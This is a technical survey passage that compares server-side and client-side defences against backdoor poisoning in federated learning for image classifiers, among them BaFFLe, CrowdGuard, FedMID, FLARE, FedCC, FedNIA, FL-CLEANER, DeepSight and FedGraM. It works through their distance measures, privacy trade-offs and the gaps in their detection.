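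To test for a backdoor directly, the server would need to guess the trigger, and there are too many possibilities to try them all. Even a 5 × 5 pattern of black and white pixels has about 34 million versions, and each fits in 784 places on a 32 × 32 image, which makes about 26 billion combinations. The server could instead search for a pattern that pushes many images into the same class. Finding one would not prove poisoning, because Dao and colleagues found that an optimised trigger can also work on a clean model. The server would have to show that the pattern works much better on one client's model than on the others.

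### Secure aggregation hides the local models

FedMID, FedNIA, FLARE and FedGraM require the server to have each client's local model. This is a privacy risk because a model can leak information about its training data. An attacker with access to the parameters may be able to find out whether a particular record was in the data and, in some cases, reconstruct whole inputs.

Secure aggregation reduces this risk by showing the server only the sum of the updates. In one well-known method, the clients add random numbers that cancel out in the sum. Take three clients with updates of +0.2, +0.4 and −6.0 for some parameter. Each pair of clients secretly agrees on a random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. Suppose clients 1 and 2 agree on 5, clients 1 and 3 on 2, and clients 2 and 3 on −1. The clients then send

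$$0.2 + 5 + 2 = 7.2$$
$$0.4 - 5 - 1 = -5.6$$
$$-6.0 - 2 + 1 = -7.0$$

The sum is −5.4, the same as the sum of the true updates. Real systems choose the random numbers so that a single message reveals nothing about the client's update. The server can still average the updates, but it can't see that client 3's update was −6.0, and it has no local model to run on test inputs. Parameter-based defences such as Krum have the same problem, because they also need to see individual updates.

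Hallaji and colleagues argue that FedNIA causes no additional exposure, because the server tests with noise and already has the clients' parameters. This is true if clients trust the server with their parameters, but clients who use secure aggregation do so because they don't trust the server with them.

### Letting clients test the global model

The clients have far more test data than the server could collect, and they can use it without sending it anywhere. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) has them vote on the global model after each round. The server doesn't have to see any individual local model, so the method works with secure aggregation.

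The server sends the new global model and the 21 most recently accepted ones to ten randomly chosen clients. Each client runs these models on its own labelled data and calculates, for every class, how often each model misses images of that class and how often it wrongly assigns other images to it. With ten classes, this gives 20 error rates per model. The client then calculates how the rates changed from each model to the next, and votes to reject the new model if the latest change is an outlier compared with earlier ones. If enough clients vote against the new model, the server discards it and continues training from the previous one.

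The defense relies on a new backdoor disturbing ordinary predictions for one or a few classes. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, a single attacker tried to make the model classify cars in front of a striped background as birds. None of the voting clients had such images. With five votes needed for rejection, the clients rejected all the poisoned models and 2% to 3% of the clean ones.

When the server ran the same test alone on its own data, it wrongly rejected 11% to 19% of clean models. In one of these comparisons, the server had about 5,000 images, while each client had about 450. Andreina and colleagues attribute the gap to the variety of the clients' data, but the voting rule alone could explain much of it. If ten clients each had an independent 15% chance of wrongly rejecting a clean model, the chance of five or more rejecting it would be only about 1%.

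Detection also depends on the number of earlier models. On FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, the clients missed every poisoned model when they compared the latest change with ten earlier ones, but missed none when they used 20.

Honest clients can vote wrongly because their own data doesn't cover the affected classes, so BaFFLe can tolerate fewer malicious voters. Suppose that half of the honest clients fail to notice a poisoned model. If three of the ten clients are malicious, an average of 3.5 honest clients vote correctly, just outnumbering the malicious ones. If four are malicious, only three honest clients vote correctly on average, so a majority of honest clients is not enough.

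BaFFLe also cannot identify which client caused the problem, so it discards the whole round, including the honest clients' updates. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten at random, about two rounds in three include at least one malicious client. An attacker who only wants to stop progress could make the server discard most of its rounds.

The main burden on clients is downloading the earlier models. At about 10 MB per model, this comes to 200 MB for each client selected in a round. Andreina and colleagues estimate that compression would reduce this to about 20 MB, but they didn't measure how well the test works with compressed models. The test reveals little private information, because clients receive only global models, which they might have received for training anyway, and the server gets one vote from each client.

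### Testing local models in trusted hardware

BaFFLe checks only final predictions, which an attacker tries to keep normal on clean images. CrowdGuard, by Rieger and colleagues, also tests models on clients' data, but it examines every layer of every local model. The server sends the local models to the clients, which would normally let a curious client extract private information from them. To prevent this, CrowdGuard runs the tests in trusted execution environments, isolated areas of a processor whose contents the computer's owner can't read. Before sending a model, the server checks remotely that the client's environment is running the agreed program. The server does its own work in such an environment too, so its operator can't see the local models either.

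For each of its images, a client measures how far each layer's output in a local model is from the same layer's output in the global model. It divides this distance by the corresponding distance for its own local model, which it assumes is clean, then subtracts one and squares the result, keeping the sign. Squaring makes unusual models stand out more. A local model with a ratio of 1.1 scores 0.01, while one with a ratio of 1.8 scores 0.64.

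The client averages these scores for each class and condenses them into a single number per model. It then uses statistical tests to check whether the numbers above and below the median are spread in the same way. If they aren't, the client splits the models into two clusters, removes the smaller one and tests again. Repeating this lets it find several different backdoors in one round.

Rieger and colleagues argue that an attacker can keep the predictions on clean images unchanged, but must still change some neurons in the deeper layers to install a backdoor. That is plausible, but those neurons may still react to clean images as they did before. The high-threshold unit in the example above would also stay inactive on clean images unless they resembled the trigger, so the evidence for CrowdGuard has to come from its experiments.

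With nine malicious clients out of 20 on CIFAR-10, the backdoor had an ASR of 80% under plain averaging and 0% with CrowdGuard. Accuracy stayed at 62%, the same as without an attack. CrowdGuard also identified every client correctly when 49 of 100 were malicious, and when each of ten clients had images from a different class. It failed only in the first round of training from random parameters, when it accepted all the models, but the backdoor didn't take hold in that round. The tests cover only CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Every malicious local model had also learned its backdoor completely, and a weaker backdoor might leave fainter traces.

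Rieger and colleagues also tested BaFFLe against an attack that keeps the malicious update close to normal ones. The ASR reached 80%, whereas CrowdGuard stopped the attack. However, Rieger and colleagues started BaFFLe at round 100 with a warm-up of 30 rounds. Andreina and colleagues had used it either on a model that was already stable or after about 500 rounds, because honest updates still change the error rates a lot early in training. The comparison may therefore understate how well BaFFLe can work.

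Trusted hardware keeps the models secret, but a malicious client can still skew its vote by feeding false data into its own test. A simple majority vote is fragile. If 49 of 100 clients are malicious and all vote to accept a poisoned model, a single honest client's mistake produces a tie. CrowdGuard instead groups clients whose votes on the whole set of models are similar and drops the smaller group. It then adopts the most common set of votes in the larger group.

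The table shows how many seconds one client took to test 20 models. SGX is Intel's trusted execution environment. In the GPU version, the models ran on a graphics processor outside SGX.

| Step | SGX | Ordinary CPU | With GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the environment remotely | 0.1 | – | – |
| Transferring the models | 4.0 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Running the models on the client's data | 19.7 | 10.5 | 4.8 |
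| Calculating the scores | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Total, including the final tests | 29.5 | 18.1 | 12.8 |

SGX adds about 11 seconds compared with an ordinary CPU, which is acceptable if local training takes much longer. The traffic is harder to reduce. With 20 clients, each must receive the 19 other local models, which makes 380 transfers per round. With 1,000 clients, there would be almost a million. Rieger and colleagues have a few large organisations in mind, such as hospitals, and for bigger systems they suggest letting only some of the clients test. But a small random sample could again have a malicious majority. Phones are also a problem because, although many have trusted hardware, manufacturers restrict what can run on it.

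Rieger and colleagues describe an earlier defence by Zhao and colleagues that also sends local models to other clients, but adds noise to the models' parameters to protect private information. Too little noise still leaks this information, while too much makes the clients' tests unreliable. The clients check only accuracy, which a backdoor can leave unchanged. In the CrowdGuard comparison, the backdoor had an attack success rate of 100% against this defence.

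### Keeping the test on the server

Secure multi-party computation would avoid both special hardware and sending local models to other clients. Several servers each hold a random-looking share of every update and jointly compute on these shares, so no server can read an update. Rieger and colleagues say such methods put a significant burden on clients and servers, but give no measurements.

The burden would be especially heavy for output-based defences, because the servers would have to run whole networks on the shares. With 50 clients and 100 noise inputs, FedNIA passes 5,000 inputs through a network in every round. For a ResNet-18 adapted to small images, this takes about 2.8 trillion multiplications, compared with about 14 billion for calculating the distances between all pairs of 50 updates, as Krum does.

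Trusted hardware on the server alone looks more practical for defences that test with noise. Researchers have already run Krum inside SGX, and a server could run FedMID the same way. The protected program would decrypt the local models, test them on noise and release only the combined update. No client would receive another client's model. But clients would have to trust the processor's isolation, and researchers have extracted data from this kind of protected environment through side channels such as patterns in memory use. Rieger and colleagues leave these attacks out of their threat model.

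## Comparing the local models with one another

After running every local model on the same test inputs, the server must measure how much any two models differ. Subtracting one model's intermediate outputs from the other's, unit by unit, would make two models with the same hidden units in a different order seem far apart. FedMID avoids this by comparing distances between inputs. FLARE compares the output vectors themselves, so the order of the units still matters.

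### FedMID's distance matrices

Let $z_k^{(l)}$ be the output of layer $l$ for test input $k$, and let there be $M$ test inputs. For each client $i$ and each layer, the server calculates the Euclidean distance between the outputs for every pair of inputs $a$ and $b$:

$$S_i^{(l)}[a,b]=\left\|z_a^{(l)}-z_b^{(l)}\right\|$$

The difference between clients $i$ and $j$ in that layer is the mean absolute difference between their matrices:

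$$D_l(i,j)=\frac{2}{M^2}\sum_{a\lt b}\left|S_i^{(l)}[a,b]-S_j^{(l)}[a,b]\right|$$

The sum counts each pair of inputs once, and the factor of 2 is there because each pair appears twice in a matrix.

Han and colleagues took the idea from relational knowledge distillation, which trains one network to copy how another network's outputs relate to each other.

Take a layer with two hidden units and three test inputs. Client A's outputs are (10, 0), (13, 0) and (10, 4). Client B's are (10, 0), (10, 4) and (13, 0), so B responds to input 2 as A does to input 3, and vice versa. Their distance matrices are

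$$S_A=\begin{pmatrix}0&3&4\\3&0&5\\4&5&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad S_B=\begin{pmatrix}0&4&3\\4&0&5\\3&5&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Four of the nine entries differ, each by 1, so the difference between the clients is 4/9, or about 0.44.

Now swap client A's two hidden units. The outputs become (0, 10), (0, 13) and (4, 10), but the distances are still 3, 4 and 5, so the difference from the original model is zero. The same holds for any orthogonal matrix $Q$, which can reorder, rotate or reflect the outputs but not stretch them:

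$$\|z_1Q-z_2Q\|=\|(z_1-z_2)Q\|=\|z_1-z_2\|$$

Rotations matter less in practice than reorderings. ReLU outputs can't be negative, and rotating them usually makes some negative, so a ReLU layer can rarely produce a rotated version of another layer's outputs. Adding the same constant to a unit's output for every input also leaves the matrix unchanged, because the constant cancels in the subtraction.

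Rescaling the outputs changes the matrix. If all of A's outputs double, the distances become 6, 8 and 10, and the difference from the original is 2 × (3 + 4 + 5)/9 = 2.67, six times the difference between A and B. But halving the next layer's weights would cancel the doubling, and the network would compute the same function as before. FedMID can therefore measure a large difference between two models whose functional mappings are identical, although Han and colleagues describe it as a direct comparison of functional mappings.

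Scale may matter even more when the test inputs are random noise. Two noise images of CIFAR-10's size each contain 3,072 independent values. The distance between them is about 78, with a standard deviation of only 1, so all pairs of inputs are almost equally far apart. If a hidden layer preserves much of this uniformity, its distance matrix contains little information about which inputs the model treats as similar. Two clients' matrices would then differ mainly in their average, which reflects how strongly the layer responds to noise. This average could still separate malicious clients from honest ones, but it would be a simpler signal than the name "relational knowledge" suggests. Dividing each matrix by its mean before comparing them would show how much of FedMID's performance depends on scale alone.

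### Why FedMID includes the final scores

FedMID also builds a distance matrix from the logits, the raw class scores that the network turns into probabilities. Han and colleagues include the logits to stop attacks that change only the last layer. These attacks leave the hidden outputs unchanged, so a defence that compared only hidden layers would not detect them.

The logit matrix doesn't catch all of these attacks. The order of hidden units is arbitrary, but each output unit stands for a particular class. Suppose an attacker trains honestly and then swaps the output weights for cats and dogs. Its model now labels cats as dogs and dogs as cats, but the distances between its logit vectors stay the same. Averaging limits the damage as long as such attackers are a minority. If a fifth of the clients do this and all the models are otherwise identical, the averaged model still scores "cat" above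 "dog" for a cat photo, with 60% of the original lead.

A more serious gap is that FedMID can't detect a constant added to a model's logits. Each output unit normally adds a constant, its bias, to its score. An attacker could train honestly and then add 1,000 to the bias for "bird", so that its model classifies every image as a bird. The extra 1,000 is in every logit vector and cancels when the server calculates distances, so all of FedMID's matrices are the same as for the honest model. With 20 equally weighted clients, the global model's bias for "bird" would rise by 50, which is probably enough to make it classify every image as a bird too. None of the three attack scenarios in the FedMID paper includes this attack. The server could detect it by also comparing the logits directly, class by class, since the output units have a fixed order.

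### FLARE's discrepancy measure

In FLARE, the server collects the outputs of the last hidden layer, also called the penultimate layer, for each of its $m$ test images. This gives client $i$ a set of vectors $R_i$. Wang and colleagues compare two such sets using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistic for judging whether two samples come from the same distribution. It uses a Gaussian kernel, a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

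$$k(a,b)=\exp\left(-\frac{\|a-b\|^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

The width $s$ controls how quickly the similarity falls. The discrepancy between clients $i$ and $j$ is

$$\mathrm{MMD}(R_i,R_j)=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\left[\sum_{\substack{a,b\in R_i\\a\neq b}}k(a,b)+\sum_{\substack{a,b\in R_j\\a\neq b}}k(a,b)-2\sum_{a\in R_i}\sum_{b\in R_j}k(a,b)\right]$$

The first sum is large if client $i$'s vectors are close together, and the second is large if client $j$'s are. The third is large if the two clients' vectors are close to each other, so it roughly cancels the first two when the sets overlap. When the sets are far apart, the third sum is close to zero and the discrepancy is high.

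With ten images, each of the first two sums has 90 terms and the third has 100. Suppose the average similarity within each client's set is 0.8. The discrepancy is then (72 + 72 − 60)/90 = 0.93 if the average similarity between the two sets is 0.3, and (72 + 72 − 160)/90 = −0.18 if that average is also 0.8.

The second result should be zero but is negative because the formula divides the 100 terms of the third sum by 90. Wang and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, but an unbiased estimate would divide that sum by 100. The error is harmless here because FLARE uses only the ranking of pairs of clients, and for a fixed number of images, the formula ranks them in exactly the same order as the standard biased estimate. The standard estimate also counts each vector's similarity to itself and is zero for identical sets.

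The width of the kernel matters more. If two 128-dimensional vectors differ by 1 in every component, they are about 11.3 apart. With a width of 1, their similarity is practically zero, and with a width of 1,000 it is practically one. In either case, near and distant vectors get almost the same similarity, so the width has to be close to the typical distance between vectors.

Wang and colleagues chose MMD because they have only ten vectors per client, each with 128 components. MMD needs only the similarities between pairs of vectors, while traditional parametric tests make strong assumptions about the distribution and need enough data to estimate its parameters. Hotelling's test, for example, compares two averages and has to invert a 128 × 128 covariance matrix. When that matrix is estimated from two groups of ten vectors, its rank is at most 18, so it has no inverse.

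That makes it possible to calculate MMD with ten images, but ten images still cover very little of what a model can do. A significance test would also require independent samples, and the two clients' vectors aren't independent because they come from the same ten images. This matters less for FLARE, because it ranks clients and doesn't test for significance.

MMD also ignores which image produced which vector. Clients A and B in the earlier example have the same three vectors in a different order, so their discrepancy is the lowest possible, even though their vectors for input 2 are 5 apart. FLARE's ten images all belong to one class, so swapping their vectors would probably do little harm. But a server with equal numbers of cat and dog images could miss a model that swapped the cat and dog vectors, unless it calculated the discrepancy separately for each class.

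### What FLARE's two propositions establish

Wang and colleagues support their choice of layer with two propositions about how the penultimate output $r$ leads to a prediction. The final layer has a weight vector $\omega_k$ for each class $k$, and the logit for that class is $r^T\omega_k$. According to the first proposition, the model considers class $k$ more likely than class $l$ if

$$\|r-\omega_l\|^2-\|r-\omega_k\|^2>\|\omega_l\|^2-\|\omega_k\|^2$$

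This follows from expanding the squared distances, since $\|r-\omega_k\|^2=\|r\|^2-2r^T\omega_k+\|\omega_k\|^2$. If all the weight vectors have the same length, the right-hand side is zero, and the model picks the class whose weight vector is closest to $r$.

Wang and colleagues therefore regard each weight vector as the centre of its class and hypothesise that the outputs for a class cluster around it. The proposition doesn't guarantee this, because the closest weight vector can still be far away. Suppose the weight vectors are (1, 0) for cats and (0, 1) for dogs. The output (10, 0) corresponds to a probability of almost 1 for cat, but it is 9 away from the cat vector and 10.05 from the dog vector. The evidence for clusters comes from the paper's plots of actual outputs.

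The second proposition limits how much two predictions can differ. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probability vectors for the penultimate outputs $r_1$ and $r_2$, and $\Omega$ is the matrix of final-layer weights, then

$$\|q_1-q_2\|\le\|\Omega\|\,\|r_1-r_2\|$$

The norm $\|\Omega\|$ is the largest factor by which the final layer can stretch a vector. If this factor is 2 and the outputs are 0.05 apart, the probability vectors are at most 0.1 apart.

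This inequality assumes that both outputs pass through the same final layer, but two clients have two final layers. Since $\Omega_1r_1-\Omega_2r_2=\Omega_1(r_1-r_2)+(\Omega_1-\Omega_2)r_2$, the bound for two clients needs a second term:

$$\|q_1-q_2\|\le\|\Omega_1\|\,\|r_1-r_2\|+\|\Omega_1-\Omega_2\|\,\|r_2\|$$

Wang and colleagues argue that the final layers should be very similar, because the clients start from the same model and train for only a few steps. This is reasonable for honest clients, but a malicious client can send any final layer. If it trains honestly and then replaces only that layer, its penultimate outputs are those of an honest model, so FLARE does not detect the replacement. FedMID's logit matrix would reveal many such replacements, but not ones that swap classes or add constants.

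The proposition requires two models to have similar outputs for the same input, but a low MMD doesn't ensure that, as clients A and B show. The bound also doesn't work in reverse. With the cat and dog weights above, the outputs (10, 0) and (20, 0) are far apart but lead to practically the same prediction.

Even where the bound applies, it covers only the inputs that the server tests. If two models have nearly the same final layers and nearly the same penultimate outputs on ten clean photos of shirts, they make nearly the same predictions on those photos, but they may still disagree completely about a shirt with a trigger on it. The propositions therefore can't show that FLARE detects backdoors using clean images, and the evidence has to come from experiments.

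### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) combines features of both measures. Like FedMID, it compares relations between inputs, and like MMD, it can use a Gaussian kernel. For each model, the server builds a matrix of similarities between the outputs for every pair of inputs. It centres the matrices by subtracting averages so that every row and column sums to zero. If $K$ and $L$ are the centred matrices of two models, then

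$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{a,b}K_{ab}L_{ab}}{\sqrt{\sum_{a,b}K_{ab}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{a,b}L_{ab}^2}}$$

CKA gives a value between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the two matrices are identical apart from their scale. Linear CKA uses the dot product of two outputs as their similarity, while kernel CKA uses the Gaussian kernel.

*FedCKA* (2026) applies CKA in this way to driving models, to decide which layers each client should keep instead of sharing. It feeds the same samples to both models and compares their layer outputs, so the order of the neurons doesn't affect the score.

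The table compares client A from the earlier example with altered versions of itself. The MMD column uses a kernel width of 2 and the standard biased estimate, so a value of zero means the two are identical.

| Change to client A's outputs | FedMID distance (0 = alike) | MMD (0 = alike) | Linear CKA (1 = alike) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two hidden units | 0 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Add 20 to the second unit's outputs | 0 | 0.89 | 1 |
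| Double all the outputs | 2.67 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Multiply the first unit's outputs by 10 | 11.6 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Exchange the outputs for inputs 2 and 3 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.91 |

The next layer could cancel any of the first four changes with suitable weights and biases, so that the network computes the same function as before. FedMID's distance ignores two of these changes, linear CKA ignores three, and MMD ignores none. The change in the last row alters how the model treats two inputs, but MMD doesn't detect it.

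MMD's sensitivity to the order of units may be an advantage in federated learning, because honest clients' units rarely change order and a model with reordered units would damage the average.

### FedCC and PenTiDef compare weights

Two defences use CKA to find malicious clients. Both are described in their papers as comparing penultimate-layer representations, as FLARE does, but their algorithms compare that layer's weights.

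*FedCC* (Jeong, Son and colleagues, 2022) defines the representation as the output of the second-to-last layer, but its algorithm compares that layer's weights instead. It calculates kernel CKA between the weights in each local model and those in the global model, then splits the clients into two clusters by their scores. This makes FedCC a parameter-based defence, though with an unusual measure of similarity. It needs no test data because the server doesn't run any of the models.

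CKA ignores different changes when it is applied to weights rather than activations. It needs a list of items to compare in both models, and without test inputs, either the rows or the columns of the weight matrix have to serve as those items. In FedCC's network for CIFAR-10, the layer has 128 units with 256 incoming weights each. If each unit's incoming weights count as one item, reordering the units has the same effect on CKA as exchanging inputs in the last row of the table, where linear CKA falls to 0.91. The score can therefore fall even if the client reorders the next layer to match, so that the network still computes the same function.

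Jeong and colleagues also base their theoretical argument for FedCC on the finding in FLARE that honest clients have similar penultimate representations. But Wang and colleagues found this similarity in outputs on test images, which doesn't imply that the weights are similar too.

Jeong and colleagues tested FedCC on CIFAR-10 with five measures, against two untargeted attacks and a backdoor, each with IID and uneven data. Kernel CKA gave the highest accuracy in all six tests, but it never led the runner-up by more than 1.7 percentage points. The runner-up changed from test to test, and each of the other measures did much worse than kernel CKA at least once. In one test with IID data, accuracy was 10.0% with linear CKA, no better than guessing among ten classes, compared with 69.2% for kernel CKA and 69.1% for plain Euclidean distance. The results are good evidence that kernel CKA is consistent,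 but they don't show that weights are a better basis for comparison than outputs. In slides on the method, Jeong, Son and colleagues (2025) say that FedCC is also limited because it has no formal guarantees and assumes that all clients use the same network architecture.

*PenTiDef* (Phan, Nghi and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to detecting intrusions in industrial networks, with a blockchain in place of the central server. Each client adds random noise to its weights before sending them, to protect its data. The system compresses the penultimate layer's weights with an autoencoder, a network that learns to turn its input into a short code and reconstruct the input from that code. It then calculates linear CKA between each client's code and the global model's.

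One attack that Phan and colleagues test multiplies all of a client's weights by a constant. This doesn't change linear CKA, so without the autoencoder, the inflated weights would get the same score as the originals. If PenTiDef's score detects this attack, it must be because inflating the weights changes more than the scale of the autoencoder's code.

The privacy noise could also make honest and malicious clients harder to tell apart. Each client draws its noise level at random between 0 and 0.2, so an honest client with a lot of noise may look less like the global model than one with little. In one test with IID data and eight malicious clients out of 20, most honest clients still scored above 0.8 and most malicious ones below 0.6. With uneven data, the honest clients' scores fell by about 0.1.

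### Which layer to compare

FLARE, FedCC and PenTiDef all focus on the penultimate layer. Jeong and colleagues measured the distance between honest and malicious clients in each layer and found that it was largest in the penultimate one. They attribute this to later layers being more sensitive to each client's data. But that sensitivity also affects honest clients whose data is unusual.

*PLayer-FL* (2025), a study of which layers clients should share, used CKA to compare the layer outputs of clients that had trained on non-IID data for one epoch. The outputs were very similar across clients in the early layers and differed more with depth. A client that stands out in the penultimate layer may therefore be an honest one with different data, such as a hospital that mostly treats children.

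Other layers may help tell the two cases apart. In the journal version of the FLARE paper, Wang and colleagues also tested other deep layers and concluded that these layers contain critical information for detecting poisoned models. FedMID uses all the layers, so a client doesn't look suspicious just because it is unusual in one of them. However, this could also dilute the evidence of a backdoor that affects only a few layers.

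### When the measures miss a difference in behaviour

A single extreme input can dominate CKA. Suppose a layer has one unit, with outputs of 1, 1, −1 and −1 for four inputs in one model and 1, −1, 1 and −1 in another. The outputs are uncorrelated, so linear CKA is 0. Now add a fifth input for which both models output 20. Linear CKA jumps to 0.98, although the outputs for the first four inputs haven't changed. FedMID's distance falls only from 1.00 to 0.96, because it doesn't square the outputs or divide by their overall size. A server that uses CKA on outputs should therefore check for test inputs that produce extreme outputs, as unfamiliar inputs such as random noise could well do.

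FedMID has the opposite problem with rare responses, because it averages over all pairs of inputs. With 100 noise inputs, each input is in 99 pairs. If a poisoned model's output for one input moves by a distance $\delta$ and the others stay the same, each of those 99 distances changes by at most $\delta$. The mean absolute difference is then at most

$$\frac{2\times 99\,\delta}{100^2}\approx 0.02\,\delta$$

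If honest clients typically differ by 0.1 in that layer, the output for that one input could change by 5 without making the client stand out. The server could use the largest difference between two matrices instead of the mean, so that averaging would not dilute a single unusual response. But the largest difference between two honest models also depends on a single pair of inputs, so it would vary more from client to client than the mean.

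## Judging each local model against a standard

FedMID and FLARE compare every local model with every other, which takes 1,225 comparisons for 50 clients. Several other defences score each model separately, so 50 measurements are enough. Some measure how far each model is from a reference, such as the global model the server sent out at the start of the round. Others use a property of the model's outputs, such as how well they separate the classes.

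A score of this kind depends on an assumption about what poisoning does to a model. The assumption differs between defences, with some based on a malicious client's model changing too much and others on it changing too little.

### FedNIA: reconstructing activations on noise

FedNIA's server averages each unit's output, or activation, over the noise inputs for every local model and for the current global model. It then trains an autoencoder to reconstruct the global model's averages from a short code, and passes each client's averages through it. The server excludes clients whose reconstruction errors are far above the mean.

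The autoencoder keeps training from one round to the next, so it could learn how activations normally change together. Suppose a network has two units whose average activations in successive global models were (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), and the autoencoder can now reconstruct any point on that line. A client at (4, 8) has moved further in the direction training was already taking. It is 2.2 away from the current global model, but its error is zero because it lies on the line. A client at (4, 6) is only 1 away from the global model, but the nearest point on the line is (3.2, 6.4), so its error is about 0.9.

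It isn't clear that FedNIA's autoencoder learns anything like this. Each round supplies only one vector of averages, and the easiest way to reproduce it is to output it regardless of the input. The error would then be just the distance from the global model's averages. Hallaji and colleagues don't report a comparison with that simpler score.

The layers also count differently in training and in scoring. The autoencoder's training loss averages the errors of the separate layers, so that large layers don't dominate. But the score that decides whether a client stays is

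$$e_i=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left\|\bar A_i-\hat A_i\right\|^2}$$

where $\bar A_i$ is the vector of client $i$'s averages for all layers together, $\hat A_i$ is its reconstruction and $n$ is the number of clients. In the network for handwritten characters, the hidden layers have 640 units. If there are ten output units and all units have similar errors, the output layer accounts for only 1.5% of the squared error. This matters for the attack that adds 1,000 to the bias for "bird", which FedMID can't detect. It does change FedNIA's vector, but only in the output probabilities, and two sets of probabilities can never be more than √2 apart. Differences in the hidden units could easily hide that.

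The first version of the paper, from February 2025, had a filtering formula that discarded the clients with low errors and kept the others, evidently by mistake. The current version corrects it. In the first version, Hallaji and colleagues also gave each client a random sample of the same size and called the split non-IID, although such samples all have roughly the same mix of classes. They now use a Dirichlet split with parameter 0.5. They have also added CIFAR-10, a test of different thresholds and an attack that they call adaptive, although the attackers don't know the defence.

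### FL-CLEANER: deviations from the clients' centre

Ben Ghali, Coatrieux and Bellafqira (2025), in *FL-CLEANER*, also score clients by reconstruction error, but their server trains its autoencoder before federated learning begins, which requires a small labelled dataset. They found 250 images sufficient against untargeted attacks and 500 against backdoors. They call these images a "trigger set", but the images are clean and unrelated to a backdoor's trigger.

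The server trains a copy of the initial global model on these images. It ignores the activations from the first ten passes over the data, which are erratic, and saves those from the next ten. It then trains a conditional variational autoencoder on the saved activations. This network is variational because it encodes each input as a distribution of codes rather than a single code, and conditional because it also receives the image's class. A deviation that is normal for a picture of a shirt can therefore be abnormal for a picture of a shoe.

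The server normalises the activations before passing them to the autoencoder. In each round, it runs the images through all the local models and finds the geometric median of their activations, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. It then subtracts this median from each client's activations and applies a sigmoid function, which maps the differences to the range from 0 to 1. For a single activation, the geometric median is the ordinary median. If five clients have values of 4.0, 4.2, 4.4, 4.6 and 40, the median is 4.4, while the mean is 11.4. The normalised values are 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 1.00.

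Centring deals with the drift in activations during training. Ben Ghali and colleagues say that the deviations from the median stay stable, so an autoencoder trained at the start can still judge models many rounds later. The method depends on this assumption more than any other, and it is a strong one. The server's copy is a single model, so the median used in training the autoencoder can't be taken over clients, as it is in the federated rounds. It is presumably taken over the activations for different images, and differences between images within one model may not resemble differences between honest clients.

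In FedCAM, FL-CLEANER's predecessor, honest clients with unusual data fell outside the distribution that the autoencoder had learned, and their errors were similar to the attackers'. FL-CLEANER saves activations from several stages of training to cover more of the normal variation. This should separate honest clients from those that reverse the sign of their parameters or replace them with a constant, since such models compute something quite different from an honest one. A backdoored model can behave almost normally on clean images, which may be why the server needs twice as many of these images.

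### DeepSight: signs of one-sided training data

A model can be unusual because its owner's data is unusual, so *DeepSight* (Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) doesn't treat deviation as a reason to exclude a model. DeepSight needs no data. Rieger later led the work on CrowdGuard, which needs clients' data for its tests.

One of its measures, called Division Differences, compares each local model's predictions on random inputs with the global model's. For each class $c$, the server divides the local model's probability by the global model's and averages the ratio over $N$ inputs:

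$$\mathrm{DDif}_c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\frac{p_c^{\text{local}}(x)}{p_c^{\text{global}}(x)}$$

If the global model gives "bird" a probability of 0.2 on some noise input and the local model gives it 0.5, the ratio is 2.5. A client that trained mostly on birds tends to have a high average ratio for "bird", so the ten averages form a rough profile of its data. But ratios exaggerate changes in small probabilities. A rise from 0.001 to 0.02 gives a ratio of 20, even though it hardly affects the prediction. The method also uses many more inputs than FedNIA. *Venomancer* (2024), which describes a backdoor attack, ran DeepSight with three sets of 20,000 random inputs.

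The server uses these profiles only to group clients with similar data. To decide which clients are suspicious, it uses their updates to the output layer. For each class, it adds up the absolute changes in the weights and bias of the class's output unit, squares the sum, and divides by the total of these squares for all classes. It then counts the classes whose share exceeds a set fraction of the largest share, and treats a low count as suspicious. If the fraction is a tenth, an honest client whose sums lie between 2 and 3 for all ten classes has a count of ten, since every share is at least 4/9 of the largest. A client whose sum is 6 for "bird" and 1 for every other class has a count of one, since the other shares are 1/36 of the largest. The server removes a group if enough of its members are suspicious.

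DeepSight is thus partly a parameter-based defence, and its output-based part does not use hidden-layer activations. Some later papers describe it differently. For example, *Defending the Edge* (Obioma, Sun and Mustafa, 2025) says that it clusters covariance matrices of hidden representations.

Rieger and colleagues argue that an attacker that trains on many triggered images, all with the same label, will have one-sided data and a lower count, while one that uses few will produce a weak backdoor that the honest majority dilutes. The attacker could compensate by scaling up its update, but DeepSight also shortens updates that are too long. The argument holds only if no share of triggered images is both large enough to install the backdoor and small enough to escape notice, which only experiments can settle.

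An honest client with images of a single class also has a low count. Grouping protects it if the other clients in its group have more varied data, but clients whose data differ in this way are less likely to be grouped together. DeepSight should easily detect the client that adds 1,000 to the bias for "bird", because this change is much larger than any other in the output layer. It is less suited to untargeted attacks, which can affect all classes equally.

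### FedGraM: how well the classes separate

In FedGraM, the server runs one image of each class through a local model's hidden layers and rescales each resulting vector, or embedding, to length 1. The dot product of two embeddings is then the cosine of the angle between them. The server puts all the dot products into a table, called the Gram matrix, and takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It doesn't compare the model's outputs with those of any reference model.

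With one cat and one dog image whose embeddings have cosine $c$, the matrix and its norm are

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&c\\c&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\|G\|=\sqrt{2+2c^2}$$

If the embeddings are at right angles, $c$ is 0 and the norm is 1.41. If $c$ is 0.5, the norm is 1.58, and if the model gives both images the same embedding, the norm is 2. With ten classes, the norm lies between 3.16 and 10. The server treats a high norm as a sign that the model confuses the classes, and it removes the 30% of models with the highest norms.

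The norm is an imperfect measure of separation because it is 2 both for identical embeddings and for embeddings that point in opposite directions ($c$ = −1), which are as far apart as they can be. *FedGraM* interprets a lower cosine as better separation without mentioning this case. It rarely matters in practice, because networks that apply ReLU before the embedding produce embeddings with no negative components, and so no negative cosines.

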